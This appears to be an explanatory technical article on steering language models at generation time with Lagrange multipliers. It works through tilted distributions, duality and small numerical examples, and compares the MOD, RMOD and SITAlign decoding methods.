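# Constrained decoding with Lagrange multipliers: holding a language model to several reward thresholds at generation time

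## Decoding, reward models and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained decoding with Lagrange multipliers is a method of steering a language model while it generates text. A user picks one quality to maximise, for instance helpfulness, and sets minimum levels for others, for instance harmlessness or faithfulness to a source. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities from which each next word comes, and the weights of the model stay as they were. (Programmers also use the phrase "constrained decoding" for forcing output into a grammar or a data format. In the Lagrangian version the constraints apply to average scores instead.)

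The main reason to work at generation time is that fine-tuning, which means further training of the weights, is expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may have to repeat it for every new application, user population or safety requirement. Steering at generation time needs only a frozen model, one scorer per quality, and a rule for combining the scores. Lagrange multipliers provide that rule by converting a requirement such as "keep this score above that level" into a weight on the score.

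### Tokens, rewards and the price of distance

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Decoding is the loop of drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again, until a special end-of-response token is drawn. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. π_ref(y|x) is this probability under the reference model, the frozen model that a steering method starts from.

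A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns a number r(x,y). Developers usually train it under the Bradley–Terry model on pairs of responses that people have compared. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. A cost model is the same kind of network trained on judgements of harm, so a higher number is worse and the natural constraint is an upper limit.

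Picking whatever response scores highest works badly. A reward model is most reliable on text like the text in its training data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes how unrestrained maximisation can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the model's errors. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference model:

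maximise over π: E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the new distribution π. The second contains the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x)·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β > 0 is the price per unit of distance. The divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces, so methods built on this objective can only reweight what the reference model could already have generated.

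### The tilted distribution

This problem has an exact solution. Multiply each reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β )

To see that nothing does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x,y) = β·log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z. Put this expression in place of r in the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

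E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is β·log Z, reached only when π = π_r. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, likewise derives the result from the non-negativity of KL divergence alone, without calculus. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that, by the same identity, any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_r.

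Exponential tilting is much older than language models. Physicists call π_r the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman lists separate rediscoveries in control theory, reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning of language models. The strength of the tilt depends on β. An extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. As β becomes very large, π_r approaches the reference model.

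Computing Z for whole responses is infeasible because the sum runs over every possible text. One practical substitute is best-of-N, which draws N complete responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the bound that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 2.0 for N = 20. It also cites later work that finds the output of best-of-N close to the tilted distribution. The alternative is to tilt one token at a time, so that the sum has only one term for each token in the vocabulary.

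### Scoring a response before it is finished

Tilting token by token is difficult because reward models score finished responses, while each token must be chosen before the response is complete. For example, "You can stop taking the tablets" is harmless advice if it continues "once your doctor agrees", but may be harmful if it continues "as soon as you feel better". The fragment therefore has a range of possible harmlessness scores, depending on how the response continues.

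Mudgal and colleagues handle this by assigning zero reward to every token except the last, which receives the full score of the response. The worth of a token in mid-sentence is then the score that it leads to on average. Let s stand for the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and z for a candidate next token. The action value of z for reward model i is

Q_i(s,z) = the expected value of r_i for the completed response, if z comes next and a stated policy writes the rest.

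A policy here is any rule that gives probabilities for the next token. The policy must be stated because the same token has different values under a cautious continuation and a reckless one. Mudgal and colleagues let the reference model write the rest of the response. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced SITAlign, a method that enforces thresholds at every token. The paper defines its problem using the action values of the optimal policy, but these are unavailable in practice, so SITAlign substitutes an estimate.

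There are two ways to estimate Q_i. The first is to sample several completions for each candidate token, score them and average the scores, which is slow because it must be repeated at every step. The second is to train a value network in advance. Mudgal and colleagues describe two training schemes. One fits the network to the final scores of responses sampled from the reference model. The other, CD-Q, relies on the condition that a fragment's value equals the average value of the fragments one token longer, weighted by the reference model's probability for each added token.

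Chittepu and colleagues compared CD-Q with two methods that come closer to feeding fragments straight to the reward model. ARGS scores fragments with a reward model trained on complete responses. PARGS trains a scorer on fragments, but gives each fragment the preference label of the response it came from. CD-Q did best of the three, and the researchers attribute the gap to the way each method scores fragments. However, all three token-level methods fell below the reference model on helpfulness when a separate reward model scored the responses.

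The earlier proof also works with Q in place of r and tokens in place of responses. It shows that the best next-token distribution is proportional to π_ref(z|s)·exp( Q(s,z)/β ), which is the central theorem of Mudgal and colleagues (their λ is 1/β, not a Lagrange multiplier). The whole-response optimum π_r generally gives different next-token probabilities. They are proportional to π_ref(z|s) times the *average of the exponential* exp(r/β) over completions by the reference model, whereas the token-level rule uses the *exponential of the average*. The exponential of the average is never larger, and the gap is widest for tokens that sometimes lead to very good endings and sometimes to very bad ones.

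### One score to maximise, the others to satisfy

Suppose now that there are m reward models. The first gives the primary objective, and each of the others, the secondary objectives, has a threshold b_i chosen by the user. At a single token step the problem is

maximise over π: E_π[Q_1(s,z)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

subject to: E_π[Q_i(s,z)] ≥ b_i for i = 2, …, m

where π and π_ref are now distributions over the next token only. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* takes the threshold idea from Herbert Simon's work of 1956 on bounded rationality. On its account, people often "satisfice": they pursue one or a few key goals and require only that everything else be good enough. A fixed weighted sum of scores has no such stopping point, since a further gain in harmlessness counts as much in a response that is already harmless as in one that is not.

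Each constraint applies to an average over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability under the policy. A policy can therefore satisfy it while giving substantial probability to a token with a very low Q_i, if other tokens raise the average enough.

The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective. Each one receives a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0:

L(π,λ) = E_π[Q_1] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + Σ_i λ_i·( E_π[Q_i] − b_i )

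with the sum running over i = 2, …, m. Hold π fixed and ask how small L can become as the multipliers vary. If π meets every threshold, all the brackets are zero or positive, the smallest value comes from setting every multiplier to zero, and L is just the original objective. If π misses a threshold, the corresponding bracket is negative and L falls without limit as that multiplier grows. So maximising over π the minimum over λ reproduces the constrained problem exactly: policies that break a constraint score minus infinity and drop out.

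The problem becomes easier when we reverse the order of optimisation and maximise over π first. For fixed multipliers, this is the unconstrained problem from earlier, with the combined score Q_1 + Σ_i λ_i·Q_i in place of the reward, and its solution is a tilt. We then only have to minimise over m − 1 non-negative numbers, instead of searching for a distribution on perhaps a hundred thousand tokens.

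The reversal always gives an upper bound on the best achievable value, but the two are not always equal. The dual function g(λ) is the maximum of L(π,λ) over π. If π meets every threshold, L(π,λ) is at least as large as the objective value of π, because the added terms cannot be negative. So for every choice of multipliers λ, g(λ) is at least as large as the best value any permitted policy can reach. This is called weak duality. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these bounds equals that best value. The lecture slides *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, give the standard sufficient condition for convex problems, due to Slater, which is that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare. The same condition guarantees that finite multipliers attain the lowest bound.

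The token problem is convex in the required sense because expected scores are linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. Boyd and colleagues add that a slightly weaker condition is enough for linear constraints like these. The policy may meet the thresholds exactly, rather than exceed them, as long as it lies in the interior of the set of policies, which here means that it gives some probability to every token the reference model could produce.

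### The dual function

The maximiser for given multipliers is

π_λ(z|s) = π_ref(z|s)·exp( (Q_1(s,z) + Σ_i λ_i·Q_i(s,z)) / β ) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is again the sum of the numerators over all tokens. Since the maximum of a KL-penalised objective is β times the logarithm of its normalising constant, the dual function is

g(λ) = β·log Z(λ) − Σ_i λ_i·b_i.

To find its slope, differentiate with respect to λ_i. The exponent contributes a factor Q_i/β, the β in front cancels the one below, and the remaining weights are exactly the probabilities π_λ. So

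∂g/∂λ_i = E_{π_λ}[Q_i] − b_i.

The slope is the margin by which the current tilt clears the threshold, and it is negative when the tilt falls short. Differentiating again gives the curvature,

∂²g/∂λ_i∂λ_j = Cov_{π_λ}(Q_i, Q_j) / β,

which for a single constraint is the variance of Q_i divided by β. Chittepu and colleagues prove the corresponding formulas for one ceiling on the expected cost of complete responses, where the slope has the opposite sign.

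A variance cannot be negative, so with one constraint g is convex and the expected secondary score never falls as its multiplier rises. Bisection can therefore find the right multiplier. It starts with an interval, tests the midpoint, and moves up if the expected score is too low and down if it is too high. With several constraints g is still convex, but raising λ_2 can lower the expected value of Q_3 when the two scores are negatively correlated, so the search has to adjust the multipliers together. In token-level methods, every available token may have the same Q_2. The variance is then zero and no multiplier affects that score, so either the threshold already holds or no choice at that step can meet it.

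At the optimum, each multiplier satisfies complementary slackness: λ_i·( E[Q_i] − b_i ) = 0. If λ_i is positive, then E[Q_i] = b_i. If E[Q_i] > b_i, then λ_i is zero and the constraint does not affect the output. Both λ_i and the slack E[Q_i] − b_i are zero when the unconstrained solution lands exactly on the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* is therefore not quite right in stating the converse, that a zero multiplier implies E[Q_i] > b_i.

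The multiplier also measures how much a stricter threshold lowers the objective. If a user raises b_i by a small amount, the best achievable value of the objective falls by about λ_i times that amount. Boyd and colleagues show that for an increase of any size, the loss is at least λ_i times the increase. The multiplier is in units of the primary score (net of the KL penalty) per unit of the secondary score, so its numerical size means little by itself. Doubling all the harmlessness model's scores and its threshold would halve the multiplier and leave the text unchanged.

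### A vocabulary of three tokens

A small example can be solved by hand. The reference model offers three tokens, and β = 1.

| Token | π_ref | Q_1 | Q_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

We can read Q_1 as helpfulness and Q_2 as harmlessness. The two conflict completely, since they add up to 1 for every token. The reference model's expected Q_2 is 0.3·0.5 + 0.2·1 = 0.35, which is below the threshold b_2 = 0.5.

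Without the constraint, tilting by Q_1 alone gives the weights 0.5·e ≈ 1.359, 0.3·√e ≈ 0.495 and 0.2. They sum to about 2.054, so the probabilities are 0.662, 0.241 and 0.097. Expected Q_1 rises from 0.65 to 0.782, while expected Q_2 drops to about 0.218. The slope of the dual function at λ = 0 is therefore 0.218 − 0.5 = −0.282. Because this slope is negative, the multiplier must be positive.

By complementary slackness the constraint must then hold with equality: 0.5·p_B + p_C = 0.5. The three probabilities sum to one, so half of p_A + p_B + p_C is also 0.5, and the two expressions can agree only if p_C = p_A. With a multiplier λ the weight of A is 0.5·e and the weight of C is 0.2·e^λ. Setting them equal gives e^λ = 2.5·e, hence

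λ = 1 + ln 2.5 ≈ 1.916.

The weight of B is 0.3·exp( (1 + λ)/2 ) ≈ 1.289, the weights of A and C are both 1.359, and the total is 4.008. The exact solution is p_A ≈ 0.339, p_B ≈ 0.322 and p_C ≈ 0.339. It is optimal because it meets the threshold exactly, its multiplier is positive, and it is the tilt for that multiplier.

The KL divergence of this solution from the reference model is about 0.070, so the objective is 0.5 − 0.070 = 0.430. The dual function gives the same value, ln 4.008 − 1.916·0.5 ≈ 1.388 − 0.958 = 0.430. Strong duality holds because a policy that always picks C would have an expected Q_2 of 1, well above the threshold.

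Other multipliers show what a wrong guess costs.

| λ | p_A, p_B, p_C | Expected Q_1 | Expected Q_2 | Expected Q_1 − KL | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.662, 0.241, 0.097 | 0.782 | 0.218 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| 1.916 | 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.002 | 0.527 |

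At λ = 1 all three tokens have the same combined score, so the tilt has no effect and the policy equals the reference model, which violates the constraint by 0.15. At λ = 3 the policy exceeds the threshold by more than it needs to, and the objective falls from 0.430 to almost zero. The dual function reaches its minimum at λ = 1.916. Its curvature rises from 0.110 at λ = 0 to 0.170 at the minimum, so the slope at zero is not enough to locate the minimum exactly.

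The multiplier, 1.916, measures how fast the optimal objective falls as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 should therefore lower the objective by at least 1.916·0.01 ≈ 0.0192. Solving the problem again gives an objective of 0.4106 instead of 0.4301, a loss of 0.0195. A constraint on average harmlessness is weak, since the optimal policy still picks token A, which has a harmlessness of zero, about one time in three.

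Stricter thresholds show why Slater's condition matters. The optimal multiplier is about 5.3 for b_2 = 0.9 and about 9.7 for b_2 = 0.99. At b_2 = 1, only the policy that always picks C satisfies the constraint. It has no slack and gives A and B zero probability, so both forms of the condition fail. The best value is −ln 5 ≈ −1.609, which g(λ) approaches as λ grows but never reaches, so no finite multiplier solves the problem. When b_2 is above 1, no policy satisfies the constraint, and g decreases without bound. Dymetman proves more generally that, when the number of outcomes is finite, a tilt with finite parameters can achieve any target average strictly inside the attainable range.

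Actual models behave similarly. Chittepu and colleagues tightened the budget on expected harm for a Llama model with three billion parameters, using best-of-N with 20 samples. The multiplier rose from 0.6 at a budget of −4.00 on their cost scale to 1.7 at −4.25 and 17.4 at −4.50. At −5.00, the model could not meet the constraint.

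## Fixed weights and worst-case objectives: MOD and RMOD

A Lagrange multiplier acts as a weight on a score. In multi-objective decoding (MOD), the user sets the weights directly instead of setting thresholds. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) raises whichever score is lowest and requires neither weights nor thresholds from the user.

### MOD: multiplying the probabilities of tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from M language models π_1, …, π_M, each fine-tuned for one reward. The user supplies weights w_1, …, w_M that sum to one. MOD gives a piece of text y the score

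π_1(y|x)^{w_1} · π_2(y|x)^{w_2} · … · π_M(y|x)^{w_M}

and adds the token that makes this score highest. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so one model's strong objection counts for a lot. With two models and equal weights, a token with probabilities 0.60 and 0.01 scores 0.077, while a token with 0.20 from each scores 0.20.

The rule follows from the tilted distribution. If π_i is the exact optimum for reward r_i with KL coefficient β, then r_i equals β·log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. The weighted sum Σ_i w_i·r_i is therefore β·Σ_i w_i·log(π_i/π_ref) plus another constant, and tilting the reference model by it gives

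π_ref · Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i} = Π_i π_i^{w_i}, up to normalisation.

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. MOD never calls a reward model, since the tuned models' probabilities already encode the rewards. But it needs a fine-tuned model for every objective and has to run all of them at every token. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining.

The derivation assumes that the tuned models are all optimal and share a reference model and a KL coefficient. If a developer trained one model with half the KL coefficient of the others, that model's reward would count double. The models must also share a tokenizer, though they may differ in size.

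The KL penalty also keeps the tuned model's probability above zero for every response the reference model can produce, so the rewards of all these responses can be inferred from these probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that, with penalties that allow zero probabilities, no method that uses only the reference and tuned models can be reliable. For example, suppose there is no penalty, and two rewards disagree completely about responses 1 and 2. One tuned model always writes response 1 and the other always writes response 2. A third response may be a good compromise, but both models give it zero probability, just as they would a poor response.

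### What MOD guarantees and what it achieved

The product formula is exact for whole responses, but normalising it would require summing over every possible text. Shi and colleagues avoid this sum by looking for the response with the highest score. They prove that this response is the most probable one under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward is at least some number C. The proof sets C to the weighted reward of that highest-scoring response, so C is not a threshold the user chooses. The theorem therefore means that no other response is both more probable under the reference model and at least as good on the weighted reward. MOD searches for the highest-scoring response token by token, which can miss it, and the researchers list this approximation among the method's limitations.

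They also bound the loss from imperfect tuned models. Let L be the largest error in the log-probability that any tuned model gives to any response, and let C now be a limit on the KL divergence of the reference model from each tuned model and from each ideal one. They show that the product distribution is within a KL divergence of 2·e^C·L of the ideal product, so the objective falls short of its optimum by at most β times that amount. The factor e^C is unnecessary. Errors of at most L change the weighted average of the log-probabilities by at most L, and the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most L, so the divergence cannot exceed 2L. Even this bound is weak for long texts, because an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 3 over 300 tokens. It also applies only to sampling from the product distribution, not to the token-by-token search.

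In one experiment, Shi and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups, which averages the tuned models' parameters. Retraining for each set of weights still gave better compromises between harmlessness and humour, but took more compute.

Another experiment combined three models from the Tülu 2 family, one tuned for code, one for safety and one for general quality. The weights are listed in that order, and all columns except the last are benchmark scores where higher is better.

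| Model or MOD weights | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model (7B) | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model (13B) | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| General model (13B) | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

With a weight of 0.75 on the code model, the combination scored higher on coding than any of the three models in it, while with equal weights it scored lower than all three. A user can't predict these outcomes from the weights alone, so one who needed a coding score of at least 40 would have to try different weights until one set worked.

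MOD also accepts negative weights. With weights of 5 on a helpful model and −4 on a harmless one, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26, the score for the helpful model alone, to −14.88. Lagrange multipliers cannot be negative, so a threshold method never rewards a low secondary score.

### RMOD: raising the lowest score

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, address cases where nobody knows the right weights. They set up a game between two players. One chooses a distribution π over the next block of tokens, and the other chooses non-negative weights w_i that sum to one:

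maximise over π the minimum over w of: Σ_i w_i·E_π[Q_i] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

(Their λ is 1/β.) Q_i is the action value of a block when the reference model writes the rest of the response. The second player minimises the objective by putting all the weight on the lowest expected score, so the first player maximises that lowest score minus the penalty for distance from the reference model.

The weights in this game are Lagrange multipliers. To see this, introduce a number t and rewrite the problem as

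maximise over π and t: t − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E_π[Q_i] ≥ t for every i.

With a multiplier w_i ≥ 0 on each constraint, the Lagrangian is

t·(1 − Σ_i w_i) + Σ_i w_i·E_π[Q_i] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Since t can be any number, the first term could grow without limit unless Σ_i w_i = 1. When the weights sum to 1, the term vanishes and leaves the objective of the game. RMOD is therefore a threshold method with one common threshold, which the optimisation raises as far as the KL penalty allows.

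As before, the best π for given weights is the reference model tilted by Σ_i w_i·Q_i, and the right weights minimise β times the logarithm of its normalising constant. Son and colleagues show that all scores with positive weight have the same expected value at the optimum. Any score with zero weight has an expected value at least that high.

In the three-token example of the previous section, where Q_1 and Q_2 sum to one for every token, RMOD puts a weight of 0.958 on Q_2 and 0.042 on Q_1. Both expected scores are then 0.5, and the distribution is the same as with the threshold b_2 = 0.5. A user who accepts an expected harmlessness of 0.4 could set b_2 = 0.4 instead and get an expected helpfulness of 0.6, with a multiplier of about 1.32. RMOD has no threshold to set, so it would still give 0.5 for both.

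Taking a minimum also requires the rewards to be on comparable scales. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score would not change how the reward model ranks responses, but RMOD might then give harmlessness no weight. For one dataset with five objectives, Son and colleagues rescaled each score by its mean and standard deviation. Which objective counts as worst-off then depends on the responses used for the rescaling. A threshold method can handle a constant shift in a reward by moving the threshold by the same amount.

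### The algorithm and its results

In practice, RMOD samples K blocks of B tokens from the reference model, and a value network estimates every Q_i for each block. The weights start equal, and a fixed number of gradient steps then shifts weight away from scores that are already high across the candidate blocks. RMOD appends the block with the highest weighted value to the text and starts again.

This last step departs from the theory, which calls for a random draw from the tilted distribution. Suppose the candidates are the three tokens from the example. With a weight of 0.958 on harmlessness, token C has the highest weighted value, so the algorithm always picks it, even though its helpfulness is zero and token B would have scored 0.5 on both objectives. In the theory, the scores are equal only when averaged over random draws, so always choosing the top candidate can make them unequal.

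In the exact solution of the three-token example, increasing β concentrates the weights on one score. The weight on Q_2 is 0.5 + 0.458·β until it reaches 1 at β ≈ 1.09. More generally, when β is large, the function to minimise is close to a weighted average of the reference model's expected scores, so the minimum puts all the weight on the lowest one. Son and colleagues state the opposite, that a large β spreads the weights out and a small β concentrates them. Their experiments did find more concentrated weights at small β, probably because the gradient steps become smaller as β grows, so at large β the weights barely move from their equal starting point before the algorithm stops.

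Son and colleagues tested RMOD on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, mostly with 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the lower of the two scores averaged 1.27, against 1.12 for the same procedure with fixed equal weights. These scores come from the reward models that supplied the value network's training targets. A more independent test used GPT-4o as the judge on 1,024 prompts. RMOD's lower score beat the reference model's 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence of a difference. Best-of-16 with the helpfulness reward alone reached 58.5%.

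A third experiment used up to ten objectives drawn from a dataset of human values, such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD's worst score was higher than that of equal weights throughout, although both fell as objectives were added. Searching for the weights added little time. Generating 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds with RMOD, 3.14 seconds with equal weights, and 0.32 seconds with the reference model alone.

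More recent work has reduced the computation that weighted decoding needs or changed how the scores interact, but the user still supplies the weights. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) trains a single small reward model that takes the weights as an input, whereas MOD needs a tuned language model for each objective. A reward model of this kind with seven billion parameters can guide a frozen model with 65 billion. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each objective as a party that offers the language model incentives for particular tokens. Each incentive is capped at the token's score times the user's weight for that objective. The paper proves that the resulting equilibrium maximises the user's weighted score minus a KL penalty and a penalty for pushing any token's probability close to zero.

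### Every threshold corresponds to a weight

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* criticises weighted objectives partly because suitable weights are hard to determine when the objectives conflict. With a threshold, the user doesn't have to find those weights. But at a single state, meaning one prompt with one partial response, a threshold allows no trade-offs that weights don't already allow.

If some policy can exceed all the thresholds, the solution is the reference model tilted by (Q_1 + Σ_i λ_i·Q_i)/β for some finite multipliers λ_i. A user could get the same distribution with fixed weights of 1/Λ for Q_1 and λ_i/Λ for each other score, and a KL coefficient of β/Λ, where Λ = 1 + Σ_i λ_i, because the exponent for every token would be the same.

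Conversely, any weighted solution that gives the primary score a positive weight also solves the constrained problem whose thresholds are that solution's expected secondary scores. A policy that met those thresholds and did better on the primary objective would have a higher weighted total, which is impossible because the weighted solution already maximizes that total.

In the three-token example, the multiplier 1.916 corresponds to weights of 0.343 and 0.657, with the KL coefficient β reduced from 1 to 0.343. If the user entered these weights but left β at 1, expected harmlessness would be about 0.40, below the threshold of 0.5.

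Weighted sums can reach every good compromise here because a policy may randomise between tokens, but in many optimisation problems they cannot. If token B's two scores were both 0.4 instead of 0.5, a rule that always picked the highest weighted score would never choose B, because either A or C would score at least 0.5 under any weights. It would reject B even though B would be the only single token with both scores at least 0.4.

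### Why the weight has to change

With a threshold, the required result stays fixed and the weight varies from state to state. Suppose that at a second state the same three tokens have the same scores, but the reference probabilities are reversed to 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The reference model now favours the harmless token. As before, β = 1 and the threshold for expected Q_2 is 0.5.

Tilting by Q_1 alone gives an expected Q_2 of 0.486, so only a small correction is necessary. The constraint again requires p_A = p_C. The weight of A in the tilt is 0.2·e and the weight of C is 0.5·e^λ, which gives e^λ = 0.4·e and

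λ = 1 + ln 0.4 ≈ 0.084.

The first state needed a multiplier of 1.916 for the same threshold, about 23 times the other state's multiplier. The final distribution is the same at both states.

The next table applies each multiplier to both states. The objective is expected Q_1 minus the KL divergence.

| Multiplier | Expected Q_2, first state | Expected Q_2, second state | Objective, first state | Objective, second state |
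|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.916 at both | 0.500 | 0.773 | 0.430 | 0.174 |
| 1 at both | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 0.084 at both | 0.227 | 0.500 | 0.719 | 0.430 |
| 1.916, then 0.084 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

A fixed multiplier of 1.916 meets the threshold at every state but gives up more than half of the objective at the second. A fixed multiplier of 0.084 falls well short of the threshold at the first state. MOD's weights are likewise fixed unless the user changes them from prompt to prompt. RMOD adapts its weights, reducing the weight on harmlessness from 0.958 at the first state to 0.042 at the second, but it always aims for equal scores.

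Adapting the multiplier to each state lowers the average objective, which is a disadvantage if the user cares only about averages. If the two states are equally common, a fixed multiplier of 1 gives an average harmlessness of exactly 0.5 and an average objective of 0.5, while the adaptive multipliers give an average objective of 0.430. The fixed multiplier is optimal when the threshold applies to the average over both states, but it lets harmlessness in the first state fall to 0.35. SITAlign, which did better than MOD in its developers' tests, applies the threshold to each state and computes new multipliers at every token.

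## SITAlign: thresholds enforced at every token

Mohamad Chehade and six colleagues presented SITAlign in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The method involves no training of its own, but it needs a language model already tuned for the primary objective, and it generates a lot of text that the user never sees.

### One step of the loop

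Call the tuned model the baseline model, π_BL. Given a prompt and the response so far, SITAlign picks the next token as follows.

1. Take k = 10 candidate tokens from the baseline model.
2. For every candidate and every reward model, let a language model write the rest of the response, and score the result. This score, or an average over several completions, is the estimate of Q_i.
3. Compute a multiplier λ_i for each secondary score, using a closed-form approximation to the minimum of the dual function.
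4. Multiply each candidate's probability under π_BL by exp( (Q_1 + Σ_i λ_i·Q_i)/β ) and renormalise.
5. Draw a token from the resulting distribution, append it to the response, and return to step 1 unless the token ends the response.

If the action values and the minimum were exact, step 3 would return the multipliers 1.916 and 0.084 at the two states of the previous section.

The loop does not match the problem it is meant to solve. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* first states that problem with a KL penalty for moving away from an untuned reference model, but steps 1 and 4 of the loop start from the tuned baseline model. The baseline in effect becomes the reference model, so a tilt of zero already gives a model tuned for the primary objective.

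Choosing from only ten candidates also limits which thresholds SITAlign can meet. If no candidate has an expected harmlessness above −15, no multiplier can bring the average up to −12.

Two details of the algorithm are unclear. The first is whether sampling the "top-k tokens" means taking the ten most probable tokens or making ten random draws. Random draws would count the baseline probabilities twice, once in the draw and again in step 4. The second is the strength of the tilt. Chehade and colleagues set a "decoding alignment parameter" α to 1, but their derivation uses α for the KL coefficient in the baseline model's own training, and they give no value for the coefficient in step 4. Their harmlessness scores run from about −36 to 0. With β = 1 and a multiplier of 1, a ten-point lead in harmlessness would multiply a token's odds by about 22,000, making the draw in step 5 nearly deterministic.

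### Estimating action values by rollout

Mudgal and colleagues base their action values on completions by the reference model. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transfer Q* that this gives poor results because the finished response will come from a better policy. SITAlign uses their method, Transfer Q⋆, in step 2, and four of them also worked on SITAlign.

Transfer Q⋆ aims to estimate Q⋆, the action value of the best possible policy. Taken literally, Q⋆ is of little use for choosing tokens, because it is high for almost all of them. Without a penalty for distance from the reference model, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring completion that exists, and it can follow almost any token with an excellent completion, if necessary by starting with a correction. Transfer Q⋆ instead uses completions from a real tuned model, which makes the values more informative.

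In the direct form, the tuned model was trained for the same reward r that the user wants to raise. For each candidate token, the algorithm appends the token to the text, lets the tuned model finish the response once (a "rollout"), and scores the result with r.

Chakraborty and colleagues bound how far the direct form falls short of the highest attainable reward. Write β_BL for the KL coefficient in the tuned model's training, ρ_ref for the reference model's distribution over whole responses, and ρ⋆ for a distribution that always produces a highest-scoring response. Then

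shortfall ≤ β_BL·KL(ρ⋆‖ρ_ref) − β·(total expected KL divergence of the decoder from π_BL, summed over tokens).

The first term arises because the tuned model maximizes reward minus the penalty. Its penalized reward is at least that of ρ⋆, so its reward is at most β_BL·KL(ρ⋆‖ρ_ref) below the maximum. The second term comes from the tilt. At each token the decoder could leave π_BL unchanged and incur no penalty, so any change must raise the expected reward by at least β times the distance from π_BL.

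The second term is more useful because it implies that, with exact action values, the decoder never does worse than the tuned model. The first is often too large to be informative. Suppose one 200-token response has the highest reward and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The KL divergence is then 200·ln 2 ≈ 139, so even with β_BL = 0.1 the bound allows a shortfall of about 14 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that their analysis assumes exact expectations, while the algorithm estimates them from samples.

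### When the tuned model has a different reward

Often nobody has tuned a model for the reward in question. The indirect form of Transfer Q⋆ starts from a model tuned for another reward, r_BL, and corrects for the difference by importance weighting, which means averaging over samples from one distribution with weights that make them represent another. If the available model is the exact optimum for r_BL, the ideal model for r gives a completion its probability under the available model multiplied by

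w = exp( (r − r_BL)/β_BL ) / W,

where W is the average of the same exponential over all completions of the fragment by the available model. The action value is then the average of w·r over these completions.

For example, suppose β_BL = 1 and the available model writes one of two endings after a candidate token. The first ending has r = 0 and r_BL = 1, and the model writes it 80% of the time. The second has r = 1 and r_BL = 0, and the model writes it 20% of the time. The plain average of r is 0.2. The exponentials are 0.368 and 2.718, so W = 0.8·0.368 + 0.2·2.718 ≈ 0.838 and the weights are 0.44 and 3.24. The weighted average is 0.2·3.24·1 ≈ 0.65, which is how often the ideal model for r would write the second ending.

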